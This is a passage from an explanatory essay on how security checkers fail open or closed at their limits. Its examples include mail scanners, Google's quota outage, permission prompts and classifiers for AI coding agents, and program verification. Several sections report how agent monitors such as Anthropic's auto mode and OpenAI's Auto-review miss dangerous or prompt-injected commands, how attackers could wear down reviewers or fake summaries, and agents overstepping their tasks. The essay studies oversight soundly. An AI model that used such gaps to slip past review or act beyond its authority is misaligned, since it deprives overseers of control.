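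Falling back to the last known good version suits configuration files, which have earlier versions. A new 14 MB document from a supplier has none, so a mail server that cannot scan it must still deliver it, hold it or refuse it.

### Google's quota check

Google had come to a similar view of failing open some months before Cloudflare. Every request to its cloud services goes through a program called Service Control, which helps check that the request is authorized and within the customer's quota, the amount of use they are allowed. On 29 May 2025 Google added code for a new kind of quota check. It introduced the code region by region, but the faulty part did not run during this rollout because it required a certain kind of policy that did not exist yet.

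On 12 June a policy with blank fields was inserted into Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Meet and dozens of cloud products began returning errors. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. In the large region centered on Iowa, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

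In its first report, Google (2025) said it had recovered by bypassing the quota check, which means its engineers made the system fail open by hand. In the full report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, Google promised to make this automatic by dividing Service Control into isolated parts, so that the program can still serve requests if one check fails.

Separating the checks matters as much as the default of failing open. If a quota check fails open, a few customers may briefly exceed their computing allowance, but if an authorization check fails open, strangers may read other people's mail. When both run in one program, a crash in the quota code also stops authorization, so it is unsafe to let requests through unchecked. The report does not specify which checks would fail open.

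Google had a comparable outage in February 2026, this time in a safety filter that serves all its Gemini AI models. A configuration change caused the filter to lose capacity when it handled certain requests, and customers in the affected regions received overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google Cloud (2026) promised stricter validation of changes and better alerts. It did not propose letting requests skip the filter, perhaps because a model without its safety filter could give harmful answers, whereas a missed quota check mostly uses up some of Google's capacity.

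Failing open can also stop working after a while. In July 2025 a device that controlled part of Google's network lost its connection, according to the company's report as copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). The network kept carrying traffic in a fail-open state, and 33 minutes after the first alert the engineers still saw no effect on customers. Eleven minutes later the layout of the network changed, traffic took poor routes, and some links became congested. No safety check was involved, but the episode suggests that an operator should use the time in an open state to make repairs.

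### Scanners that skip large items

Mail and file scanners often fail open on large inputs as a matter of ordinary configuration, and this isn't usually seen as a failure. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, receives messages through a small program called spamc. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *spamc* documentation, the program by default returns a message unfiltered if it is larger than 500 KB or if the filter has not answered within ten minutes. The developers call this "safe fallback", and it is safe in the sense that mail doesn't get lost.

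An administrator can turn the fallback off so that the mail server can queue a message and retry later. This works well when the filter is busy or has crashed, but it doesn't help with large messages, which spamc still returns with exit code 0, the code for success. Spamc has a code for "message was too big to process" but never uses it. If it did, the mail server could at least detect that the message had not been filtered.

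As messages get larger, a fixed size limit that once exempted a few unusual ones can also come to exempt a good part of the mail. Meyerhans (2025), in a note for users of the Debian version of SpamAssassin, described 500 KB as a conservative default that modern email is likely to exceed "fairly regularly". He advised administrators to consider a higher limit unless their machines are short of memory or processing power.

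Oracle's storage systems also let people open files above 1 GB by default without scanning them for viruses. Oracle's reasons are that scanning such files would slow the system badly and that very large files are seldom programs. Most are things like databases, which are less likely to infect a computer. Oracle suggests that sites with stricter security needs raise the size limit and block whatever still exceeds it.

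In Broadcom's *Fail close & Fail Open Policies*, the administrator picks one policy for both files that are too big and scans that take too long. The open policy lets the file through in both cases. This is simple to manage, but an administrator who only wants to keep work moving while the scanner is overloaded also permanently exempts every oversized file.

Trend Micro's mail scanner can skip large messages and attachments when they cause delays, but Trend Micro's *How do I handle large files?* warns that doing so will "effectively allow a hole in your web security". The company recommends the option only as a temporary measure. Its advice probably differs from SpamAssassin's default partly because missed malware can do lasting damage, while missed spam usually wastes a few seconds. But vendors facing much the same danger also disagree, since Oracle's product looks for viruses too and passes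 large files by default.

### Checking afterwards

A service can let an input through and finish checking it later. GitHub, which hosts software projects, does this when it scans for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that programmers sometimes leave in their code by accident. If a project has push protection turned on, GitHub scans changes before accepting them and blocks them if it finds a type of secret it recognizes. If the scan times out, GitHub accepts the changes and scans them afterward.

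The later scan makes a miss temporary, provided that it finishes and somebody acts on the result. This approach suits secrets because their owner can revoke them, which makes any leaked copy worthless. GitHub tells users to revoke real secrets that have been exposed. Until the owner revokes a leaked key, anyone who can read the project can copy it, and a public project is open to everyone. The damage depends on how long the key stays valid, and GitHub's note on timeouts sets no deadline for the second scan.

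Late checking is much less useful when the harm is immediate. A faulty kernel program can crash the machine before a second check finishes, and malware in a document may run as soon as the recipient opens it. Email falls in between, because a company can sometimes deal with a delivered message before anyone reads it. After its November outage, Cloudflare reviewed and dealt with the messages that its email service had failed to move automatically.

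GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, has had trouble with the opposite approach, in which a transfer fails if the check can't finish. *Push rule to prevent committing secrets should skip binaries* describes a GitLab check that ran past its 60-second time limit while scanning large binary files (files that are not readable text), which made the whole transfer fail. The customer turned the check off to get the code in, so the small text files it could easily have scanned went unchecked too. That left the customer with less protection than GitHub's approach would have given, since GitHub would have scanned the code later. In *Remote*, a thread on GitLab's forum, a user reports that a transfer of more than 250,000 items timed out during secret detection, and that an option meant to skip the check had no effect. Two complaints don't establish how often this happens.

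### When the sender chooses the size

The main objection to these arguments is that the sender of a file or message can often decide how big it is. An attacker who knows that a filter ignores messages above 500 KB can pad theirs to 501 KB, and vendors publish their default limits in their manuals. In the earlier example, one large message in 1,000 carried malware. That figure describes senders who aren't trying to avoid the scanner, and it could rise quickly once attackers learn about the exemption. Oracle's observation that very large files are seldom programs has the same weakness, since an attacker can pad a small malicious program past 1 GB.

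Defenders can reply that padding forces attackers to send more data. A spammer who sends a million 10 KB messages transmits 10 GB, and padding each message to 501 KB raises the total to 501 GB. This may deter bulk senders, but it will hardly hinder an attacker who needs to reach a single employee.

A better reply is to match the checker's limit to that of the system it protects. With a 128 KB buffer, Cloudflare's firewall could not hold all of a 500 KB request for analysis, but a Next.js application with default settings would accept the request, and an attacker could try to exploit that gap. With a 1 MB buffer, any request too large for the firewall is also too large for the application. This only works if the checker can handle inputs that large and the receiving system has a limit of its own. Most people's computers will open a document of almost any size, so a document checker has no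 practical limit to match.

Operators can also restrict failing open to faults that outsiders can't easily cause. A visitor to a website cannot lengthen Cloudflare's feature file or leave blank fields in Google's quota policies, so the companies' plans for handling bad configuration are much harder for an attacker to exploit than a size exemption for incoming mail. An attacker may still find another way to crash or overload a checker that fails open.

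Finally, a service that fails open can record every input it skips. Cloudflare's plan includes logging the error each time. If a company usually receives 20 oversized messages a day and one morning receives 400, an administrator who sees the count can temporarily tighten the rule. But a single padded message sent to a carefully chosen person would not stand out in the count.

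## The case for asking a person

An administrator can't tell from a count of oversized messages which ones are dangerous, but the recipient of a message may have a good idea. If she asked a supplier for its catalogue on Monday and the supplier sends a 14 MB document on Tuesday, it is probably the catalogue. If she asked for nothing, she can phone the supplier before opening it. A fixed rule for large files would either deliver the document in both cases or block it in both.

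People who use AI agents have the same kind of knowledge. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change knows whether she meant to allow a force-push, which overwrites the project's history, but the classifier has to guess.

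A person can also look at information the checker doesn't receive. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up, but the user can open the list to check.

People who would suffer from a mistake also have a reason to be careful, but that reason is weaker when much of the harm would fall on others. An employee who opens an infected document may harm the whole company, while a delay in opening it mostly harms her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who oversees an agent should not also benefit from the output under review.

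Many users want agents to consult them, at least on important matters. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### What a useful question contains

The lecture notes *Usable Security Warnings* reproduce Microsoft's NEAT guidelines, under which a security question should be necessary, explained, actionable and tested. "Necessary" comes first because changing the system can sometimes remove the decision. For example, if a scanner's limit is 10 MB and most oversized attachments are under 20 MB, doubling the limit would spare people most of the questions.

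Suppose the mail system still has to ask the employee about the 14 MB document. The prompt "This file could not be scanned. Open anyway?" wouldn't help her decide. A better prompt would show that the scanner found nothing in the first 10 MB and did not check the last 4 MB because of its size limit. It would also include a warning that a malicious document could give an attacker control of her computer, and offer to open the file in an isolated viewer or ask the sender for a smaller copy.

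The risks of an agent's command are harder to explain, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, the Makefile, and with a different Makefile the same command could delete the source code and the project's history.

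The Caper system runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access before the command takes effect. It gives the approver a short report of which files changed, what the command tried to contact, and what the report leaves out. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. In one test, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. Caper blocked the tool, and the agent completed the deployment by copying the files itself.

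The team tested this on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. With the report, the approver blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, down from 61.8% without it, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The approver was a language model, so the test doesn't show how well people would do. But a person who sees only the command lacks the same information, however carefully they read it.

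A question can also offer more choices than yes and no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action or hand over control so that the person can change it first. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend showing whether an action can be undone and letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent may respond to a rejected deletion command by trying another.

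### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of how well people check agents, to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. They approved or rejected the agent's commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

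The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that testers had approved, and missed six that testers had rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

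Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust auto mode, which lets agents work longer without interruption. The study design also removed much of the reason to ask a person, because the testers were not working on their own projects. They knew less about the purpose of each command than a real user would, and they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, most of them approved a prompt that contained a clearly dangerous command, which is strong evidence against relying on people who have to approve commands all day.

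Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. A high approval rate alone does not mean that users are careless, because if one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. Users are willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but they may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

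Anthropic then looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share data. The model scored each session for harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

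*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of these seven, and those who reviewed only the actions a model passed on to them blocked 53.9%.

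The two experiments measured different things. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many technical ones. Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome.

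A third group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Choosing to be asked is therefore poor evidence that a person will examine each request closely.

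Developers' own accounts also suggest that their attention is uneven. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who did not (43%). This may be because heavy users hear more such stories, but the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for agent use. In a smaller survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% thought they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

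When a checker reaches its limit, the classifier's answer is missing, so a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is better compared with a system that fails open or closed than with a classifier that catches 89%. The person does better than a system that fails open, unless her approval leads others to drop their own precautions. She stops far less harm than a system that fails closed, but she lets harmless work continue.

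### OpenAI's second model

OpenAI also lets a model make most of these decisions. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. An action outside the sandbox used to need the user's approval. In a mode called Auto-review, a separate model decides instead, taking into account what the user asked for and what damage the action could do.

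*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The team says sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

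In a March 2026 sample of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. This mainly shows that the model rarely blocks what users would allow. It doesn't show that the users were right, and OpenAI says it built the system partly because users approve requests without fully understanding them.

The team tested safety mostly on artificial cases, because truly dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own use. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. That figure covers three kinds of attack, and it falls to 90.2% when the team includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The team considers most of the additional misses not serious enough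 to block. In a third test, on a hard set of recorded agent sessions, Auto-review objected to at least one action in 96.1% of the sessions.

No people took these tests, so they can't show whether Auto-review is better than a careful user. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the result.

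Auto-review does not remove the person entirely. The three remaining questions in the example reach a user who has not already answered 717 others.

### What browser warnings taught

Web browsers have long asked people to make security decisions. A browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the real website. The cause may be an attacker, but it is often a badly configured server, so the browser lets the user decide whether to continue.

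Early laboratory studies were discouraging. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online. Between 55% and 100% continued past the warning, depending on the browser and the website. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Behavior in the laboratory therefore may not reflect behavior elsewhere, and the same doubt applies to Anthropic's paid testers.

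In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary use of Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For phishing warnings, which flag sites that try to trick visitors, the rates were 9.1% and 18.0%. Users continued past certificate warnings more often, at 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

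Part of the difference is probably due to accuracy, since malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while many certificate warnings were false alarms. Questions about inputs that exceed a checker's limit resemble certificate warnings, since nearly all oversized files are harmless. But false alarms cannot explain why Chrome's users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's, possibly because Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. The repetition adds more ignored warnings to Chrome's count and may also have taught people to pay less attention.

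*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google later redesigned Chrome's warning. The team replaced technical terms with one short sentence about attackers stealing information, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and moved the risky one behind a link marked "Advanced". The share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Yet in surveys with 7,537 responses, people understood the new text little better than the old. The team had wanted to explain more, but expected that people would not read a long warning.

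The redesign worked mainly by steering people toward safety, which makes sense when people lose little by leaving a website. A mail system that steered people away from every oversized document would in effect fail closed, with an override for determined users. It would stop more malware, but it would also stop more harmless documents, such as catalogues.

Repetition can make a warning less effective. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), a three-week field experiment, found that people heeded standard permission warnings less and less, but that the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues) tested dialogs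 that highlighted the most important information or briefly disabled the risky choice. Such methods can get a person to look at a question, but they don't help if the warning lacks the information needed to answer it.

### Inputs that are hard for people too

People often have the most trouble reading the same inputs that a checker can't handle. A scanner stops checking a file because it is long or deeply nested, and few people would read a 14 MB file in full. The Linux verifier stops after a million instructions, which is already far more than a developer could follow by hand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large changes or changes across several files difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

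Short inputs can be just as hard to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or endangering users' files, and links 105 of them to weaknesses in user review. In 80, the user had told the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

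Automatic classifiers that read only the text have the same weakness. When Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, ran Claude Code's auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, 62.7% ended in harm. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold, but it suggests that the 89% in Anthropic's experiment depended on the danger being visible in the command.

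A summary can help a person with material she cannot read, but it also gives an attacker another target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A summary written by the agent itself is especially risky, since an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. For this reason, it is usually better to ask an employee whether she expected a document from a particular supplier than whether the document is safe, because she can answer the first question without reading it.

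### When nobody is there, and when asking helps

Many checks run when no person is available. Kubernetes waits at most 30 seconds for a webhook, which is too short to find an administrator and explain the problem. Agents also increasingly work at night. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents work overnight and return finished work in the morning. An agent that asks a question at 2 a.m. may wait seven hours for the answer. Claude Code normally asks the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but in an unattended run it ends the process instead. A system that asks people therefore still needs a rule for whether to fail open or fail closed when nobody answers.

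When somebody is available, asking works best if it is rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending her more actions can make the system less safe. The result comes from a simulation, but arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions per run, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops an average of one every four runs. If a filter sends her only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and she catches half of those four, she stops two per run.

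How often people would be asked about inputs that exceed a limit depends on the checker. If a company with 500 employees receives 20 oversized messages a day, each employee will see one about every 25 days. But once an agent's session outgrows its classifier's context window, every later action also exceeds the limit, so the user would have to answer a question each time, just when the session has become hardest to follow.

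She also needs a summary she can read and enough time to read it. Participants in Yan's experiment who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action. That may be enough time to notice an unwanted lounge pass, but not to understand an unfamiliar script. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, which is useful only if they set aside time for it.

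It also helps if saying no is only a minor inconvenience. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's denials, so a refusal often delays the work only briefly. The employee with the 14 MB document can also refuse easily if her supplier can send a smaller copy in ten minutes. But if the document is a contract that she must sign by noon and the supplier isn't answering the phone, she will probably open it.

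## The case for accepting a narrower guarantee

If the employee opens the contract because noon is approaching, she ignores what the scanner did check. A mail system that blocks every oversized file, or delivers every one, also ignores what its scanner checked. Some computer scientists consider this wasteful, because a checker that stops at its limit has usually established something. They would keep that partial result, as long as the checker reports what it established and something else covers the rest.

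A partial result is more useful when the input divides into parts that a checker can judge separately. Suppose an archive contains 12,000 files and the scanner stops after 10,000. The mail system could deliver the files that the scanner cleared and hold back the rest. A single document is harder to divide. Word documents are ZIP archives, which have their table of contents at the end of the file. A scanner that reads only the first 10 MB of a 14 MB document doesn't reach the table that Word uses to determine what to load.

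Programs are easier because a verifier can treat each possible run separately. If it has examined every run of a certain kind, its result holds for those runs whatever happens in the others. Most methods for using an unfinished check therefore come from program verification.

### A loop explored eight times

CBMC is a bounded model checker for C programs, which means it looks for errors in every possible run up to a set length.

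Suppose a program has an array of ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, and a loop that writes to the next element on each repetition. The user's input sets the number of repetitions, from 0 to 20. The first ten writes stay within the array. The eleventh goes to element 10, which does not exist, so it overwrites whatever comes after the array in memory.

CBMC replaces the loop with copies of its contents, one inside another, each behind a test of whether the loop would have continued. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* shows this with five copies. With eight copies, the new program has no loop but does the same as the original in every run of up to eight repetitions. CBMC turns the new program into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input causes an error. Eight writes fit into ten elements, so the formula has no solution, and CBMC reports that the array check succeeded.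 The tutorial *Loop unwinding*, from model-checking, points out that CBMC explores one repetition fewer than the bound it is given, so the user has to set the bound to 9 to get eight repetitions.

CBMC can detect longer runs by adding an unwinding assertion after the eighth copy of the loop. This assertion checks that the loop has ended. A run with nine or more repetitions fails the check, and CBMC reports the failure. The user then knows that no run of up to eight repetitions writes outside the array, and that longer runs exist. If she extends the search to 11 repetitions, CBMC finds the bad write. If she then enlarges the array to 20 elements and extends the search to 20 repetitions, every check passes, including the unwinding assertion. That result covers the whole program because no run has more than 20 repetitions.

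Without the unwinding assertion, CBMC assumes that no run gets past the eighth copy. Course notes from DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm* show the line that does this, `assume (false)`, which excludes every run that reaches it. The array check then passes with no sign that the runs with 9 to 20 repetitions were excluded, which is silent truncation.

The omission also affects code after the loop. In an example from the CProver manual, a loop repeats 10,000 times and the next line is an assertion that always fails. With a small bound and no unwinding assertion, the analysis never gets past the loop, so CBMC misses the failure. The `--partial-loops` option lets the analysis leave the loop early and continue. It would find the failing assertion, but it can also report errors that could never occur in the real program.

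CBMC has added unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, according to Debian's *cbmc* manual page. Earlier versions added them only on request. The developers changed this and several other defaults to help non-experts. Users can still turn the assertions off, and the assertions do not work in the mode that generates test suites. According to the CProver manual, CBMC prints a warning when a user sets a loop bound without the assertions, or limits how complex a path may become before the tool abandons it.

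The bound weakens the result only when the checker finds no errors. If CBMC finds an error in a run of eight repetitions, that error exists whatever happens in longer runs. Bounded checking is therefore a strong way to look for bugs. Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Hardware and Software Analysis with Btor2C*, translated circuit designs from a verification competition into C, and CBMC found more bugs in them than the two best tools built for hardware.

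When CBMC finds no error within the bound, a programmer can make the result cover every run by having the program reject any request for more than eight repetitions. The runs that CBMC did not examine can then no longer happen. The program will now reject some safe requests, such as those for nine or ten writes, but a comparison of two numbers replaces a check that took too much computation.

### Passing the rest to another checker

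*Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) proposed a general form of this idea. A verifier that runs out of time or memory has often done a lot of work, but traditionally it reports only that it failed. The paper suggested that it instead output a condition under which the program is safe. If the verifier finishes and finds no error, the program is safe under all conditions. If it stops early, the condition describes the runs it has covered, for example "as long as the loop repeats at most eight times". Beyer and colleagues argued that bounded model checking, which many researchers reject as a way to verify programs because it is unsound, becomes sound once the tool states the bound as part of the result.

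Another tool can then start from the condition. One of their examples is a short program with two branches. One branch increases a counter from an arbitrary value until it reaches at least a million, then asserts that it has. The other multiplies 5 by 6 and asserts that the result is at least 5.

The researchers had two kinds of analysis, neither of which can verify the program alone. Predicate analysis uses statements such as "the counter is at least a million", so it can prove the loop correct without following every repetition, but it cannot handle the multiplication of two variables. Explicit-value analysis tracks actual numbers, so it can easily compute that 5 times 6 is 30. But it would have to follow the loop step by step, perhaps a million times, and would probably run out of time or memory. If predicate analysis runs first and shows that the loop branch is safe, explicit-value analysis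 can skip that branch and check the rest of the program.

The team tested the method on 85 programs, with 15 minutes for each, this time running explicit-value analysis first. Alone, explicit-value analysis solved 38 programs and predicate analysis solved 58. Running them in that order solved only 51, because explicit-value analysis often used up most of the time. Stopping it after 100 seconds raised the total to 67. When it also passed predicate analysis a condition describing what it had verified, the total rose to 75, and the whole set took 56% of the time. None of these arrangements gave a wrong answer.

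Passing on the condition let the pair solve 15 more programs but stopped it from solving seven others, for a net gain of eight. Seven of the 15 were versions of a single token-ring program, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the totals. The pair lost programs because the condition was sometimes so detailed that predicate analysis had to keep many cases separate that it would normally have merged. The order of the code also affected the results. To make harder tests, the team had joined device drivers to another program. For three of the drivers, passing on the condition made the combined program solvable when the driver came second, but prevented a solution when it came first.

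These conditions are also of little use to people. The largest had 640,271 states, so only another program could read it, and most verifiers can't read conditions. In *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers*, Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues dealt with the verifiers' limitation by putting a "reducer" in front of the next verifier. The reducer uses the condition to produce a smaller program that leaves out the verified parts, and the verifier checks it like any other program. *Combining Verifiers in Conditional Model Checking via Reducers*, a 2019 summary of this work, concludes that modifying existing verifiers isn't worth the effort, since a reducer works with them as they are.

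The same tool can also do the remaining work in a later run. Christakis and Wüstholz (2016), in *Bounded Abstract Interpretation*, describe an engineer who has a few minutes for analysis after each build and several hours during code review. When time runs out, their analyzer writes its findings into the program as annotations, and a later analysis continues from there.

Their example is a counter that starts at 0 and can rise to 7. Suppose the analyzer stops after covering only the values 0 and 1. It records "the counter is 0 or 1" as an unproved assumption and marks its later findings as depending on it. One such finding, that the counter stays below 585, is true, but the analyzer has proved it only for runs in which the counter never goes above 1.

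The technique made the analysis up to eight times faster, and a larger share of its warnings pointed to real bugs. The annotations also translate into ordinary code, where a variable starts as "true" and becomes "false" as soon as the counter leaves the assumed range. In principle, a program could check that variable and stop when a run goes beyond what the analyzer covered.

### Checking while the program runs

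Some programming languages have this kind of check built in. Each value has a type, such as "integer" or "text", and a compiler can reject a program that passes text to a function that needs an integer. More precise types, such as "integer from 0 to 9" or "sorted list", would catch more mistakes. But if programmers can use any property they like as a type, no compiler can decide every case, for much the same reason as in Rice's theorem.

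*Hybrid Type Checking* (Flanagan, 2006) addresses programs in which the compiler can neither prove nor disprove that a value has the right type. If the compiler rejects all such programs, it will reject some correct ones, and programmers will find it hard to predict which. Flanagan called this approach "too brittle for use in practice". But if the compiler accepts a program without a check, the value may be wrong. He proposed accepting the program provisionally and inserting a check at the doubtful point, which tests the actual value when the program runs and stops the program if the value is wrong.

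In *Sage*, Knowles, Tomb and colleagues built a language that works this way. In one example, a login function puts the user's name and password into a database query. Anyone who enters the name "admin --" can log in without a password, because the database ignores whatever follows the two hyphens, including the password test. The programmer gives the function a type that accepts only letters and digits. The compiler can't prove that a visitor's input will have this form, so it adds a check just before the login. If somebody enters "admin --", the check stops the program before it sends the query.

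Sage also uses this approach when type checking takes too long. The compiler may have to run part of the program to work out a type, and that part might never finish, so the compiler stops after a number of steps that the user can set. It then inserts a run-time check and lets the program run with a narrower guarantee. Cayenne, an earlier language with a similar limit, fails closed by reporting an error at that point and refusing the program.

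In tests on eight programs, totaling 1,221 lines, Sage's compiler had to check 5,087 claims about types. It proved 5,073 before the programs ran and left 14 to be checked at run time. Without its automatic theorem prover, it would have left 125. The programs were small and correct, so the tests show that run-time checks can be rare in such code, but they don't show how well Sage catches mistakes. The team planned to test that on larger programs.

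A failed check also helps the compiler catch later errors. Sage stores the offending value in a database, and the compiler then rejects any program that depends on the same false assumption. It can also list programs it accepted earlier that have the same fault.

Hybrid checking guarantees that the program will stop before it breaks a stated rule, but not that it will finish its work. If a login stops, the visitor can try again, but stopping a program that controls a pump or is halfway through a series of payments may do harm. Flanagan also notes that run-time checks take processor time and may reveal a mistake only after customers have the software.

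A run-time check can examine only what has happened so far, so it also cannot verify some properties. It can test whether a name contains a hyphen, but not whether the program will eventually end. The usual substitute is a timer that stops any program that runs too long, but it may also stop one that was about to finish.

### Confining what nobody has checked

With isolation, the operator limits what a program can reach, so that the damage stays small if the program turns out to be harmful. The operator does not have to decide whether the program is safe.

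Software fault isolation, which Robert Wahbe and colleagues introduced in 1993, shows how this can work inside a single machine. Suppose the operator gives an untrusted program a block of 65,536 bytes of memory, so that 16 binary digits are enough to identify any byte in the block. Before every write, a tool inserts instructions that keep the last 16 digits of the address and replace the rest with the location of the block. The write then lands inside the block, whatever address the program calculates. If the faulty loop from the CBMC example ran there, its eleventh write could still damage the program's own data, but not the operating system or another program.

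With isolation, the operator still has to check that the inserted instructions are in place and that the program cannot jump past them. This is much simpler than the check it replaces, which may never finish. A checker can do it in one pass through the code, without following every path, so the time grows only with the length of the program.

Virtual machines and the sandboxes around AI agents apply the same principle to files and networks. OpenAI's Auto-review has to judge only a small share of an agent's actions because the rest stay inside the sandbox.

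Whatever is inside the boundary remains at risk. An agent that can edit a project can also ruin it, and the user can't restore it without a copy elsewhere. If an agent writes faulty code in a sandbox and the user later installs it on a company server, the fault can affect the server. An isolated program can also run forever or fill the memory, so the operator needs to limit its running time and memory use.

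Isolation can fail too. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which a program measures small differences in timing to work out the contents of memory it is not allowed to read. Spectre affected processors from all the main manufacturers. Someone who relies on isolation instead of checking a program is trusting the hardware and software that enforce the isolation. But these stay the same from one program to the next, so experts can examine them once for everybody.

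### Analyzers that skip parts of a language

A checker can also leave something out because of what the input contains, regardless of its size. JavaScript's `eval` command runs a piece of text as code. If an analyzer cannot work out in advance what the text will be, a sound analysis has to assume that `eval` could do anything. The analyzer can then determine very little about the rest of the program, and it may produce so many false alarms that nobody uses it. Many analyzers therefore treat such an `eval` as if it did nothing.

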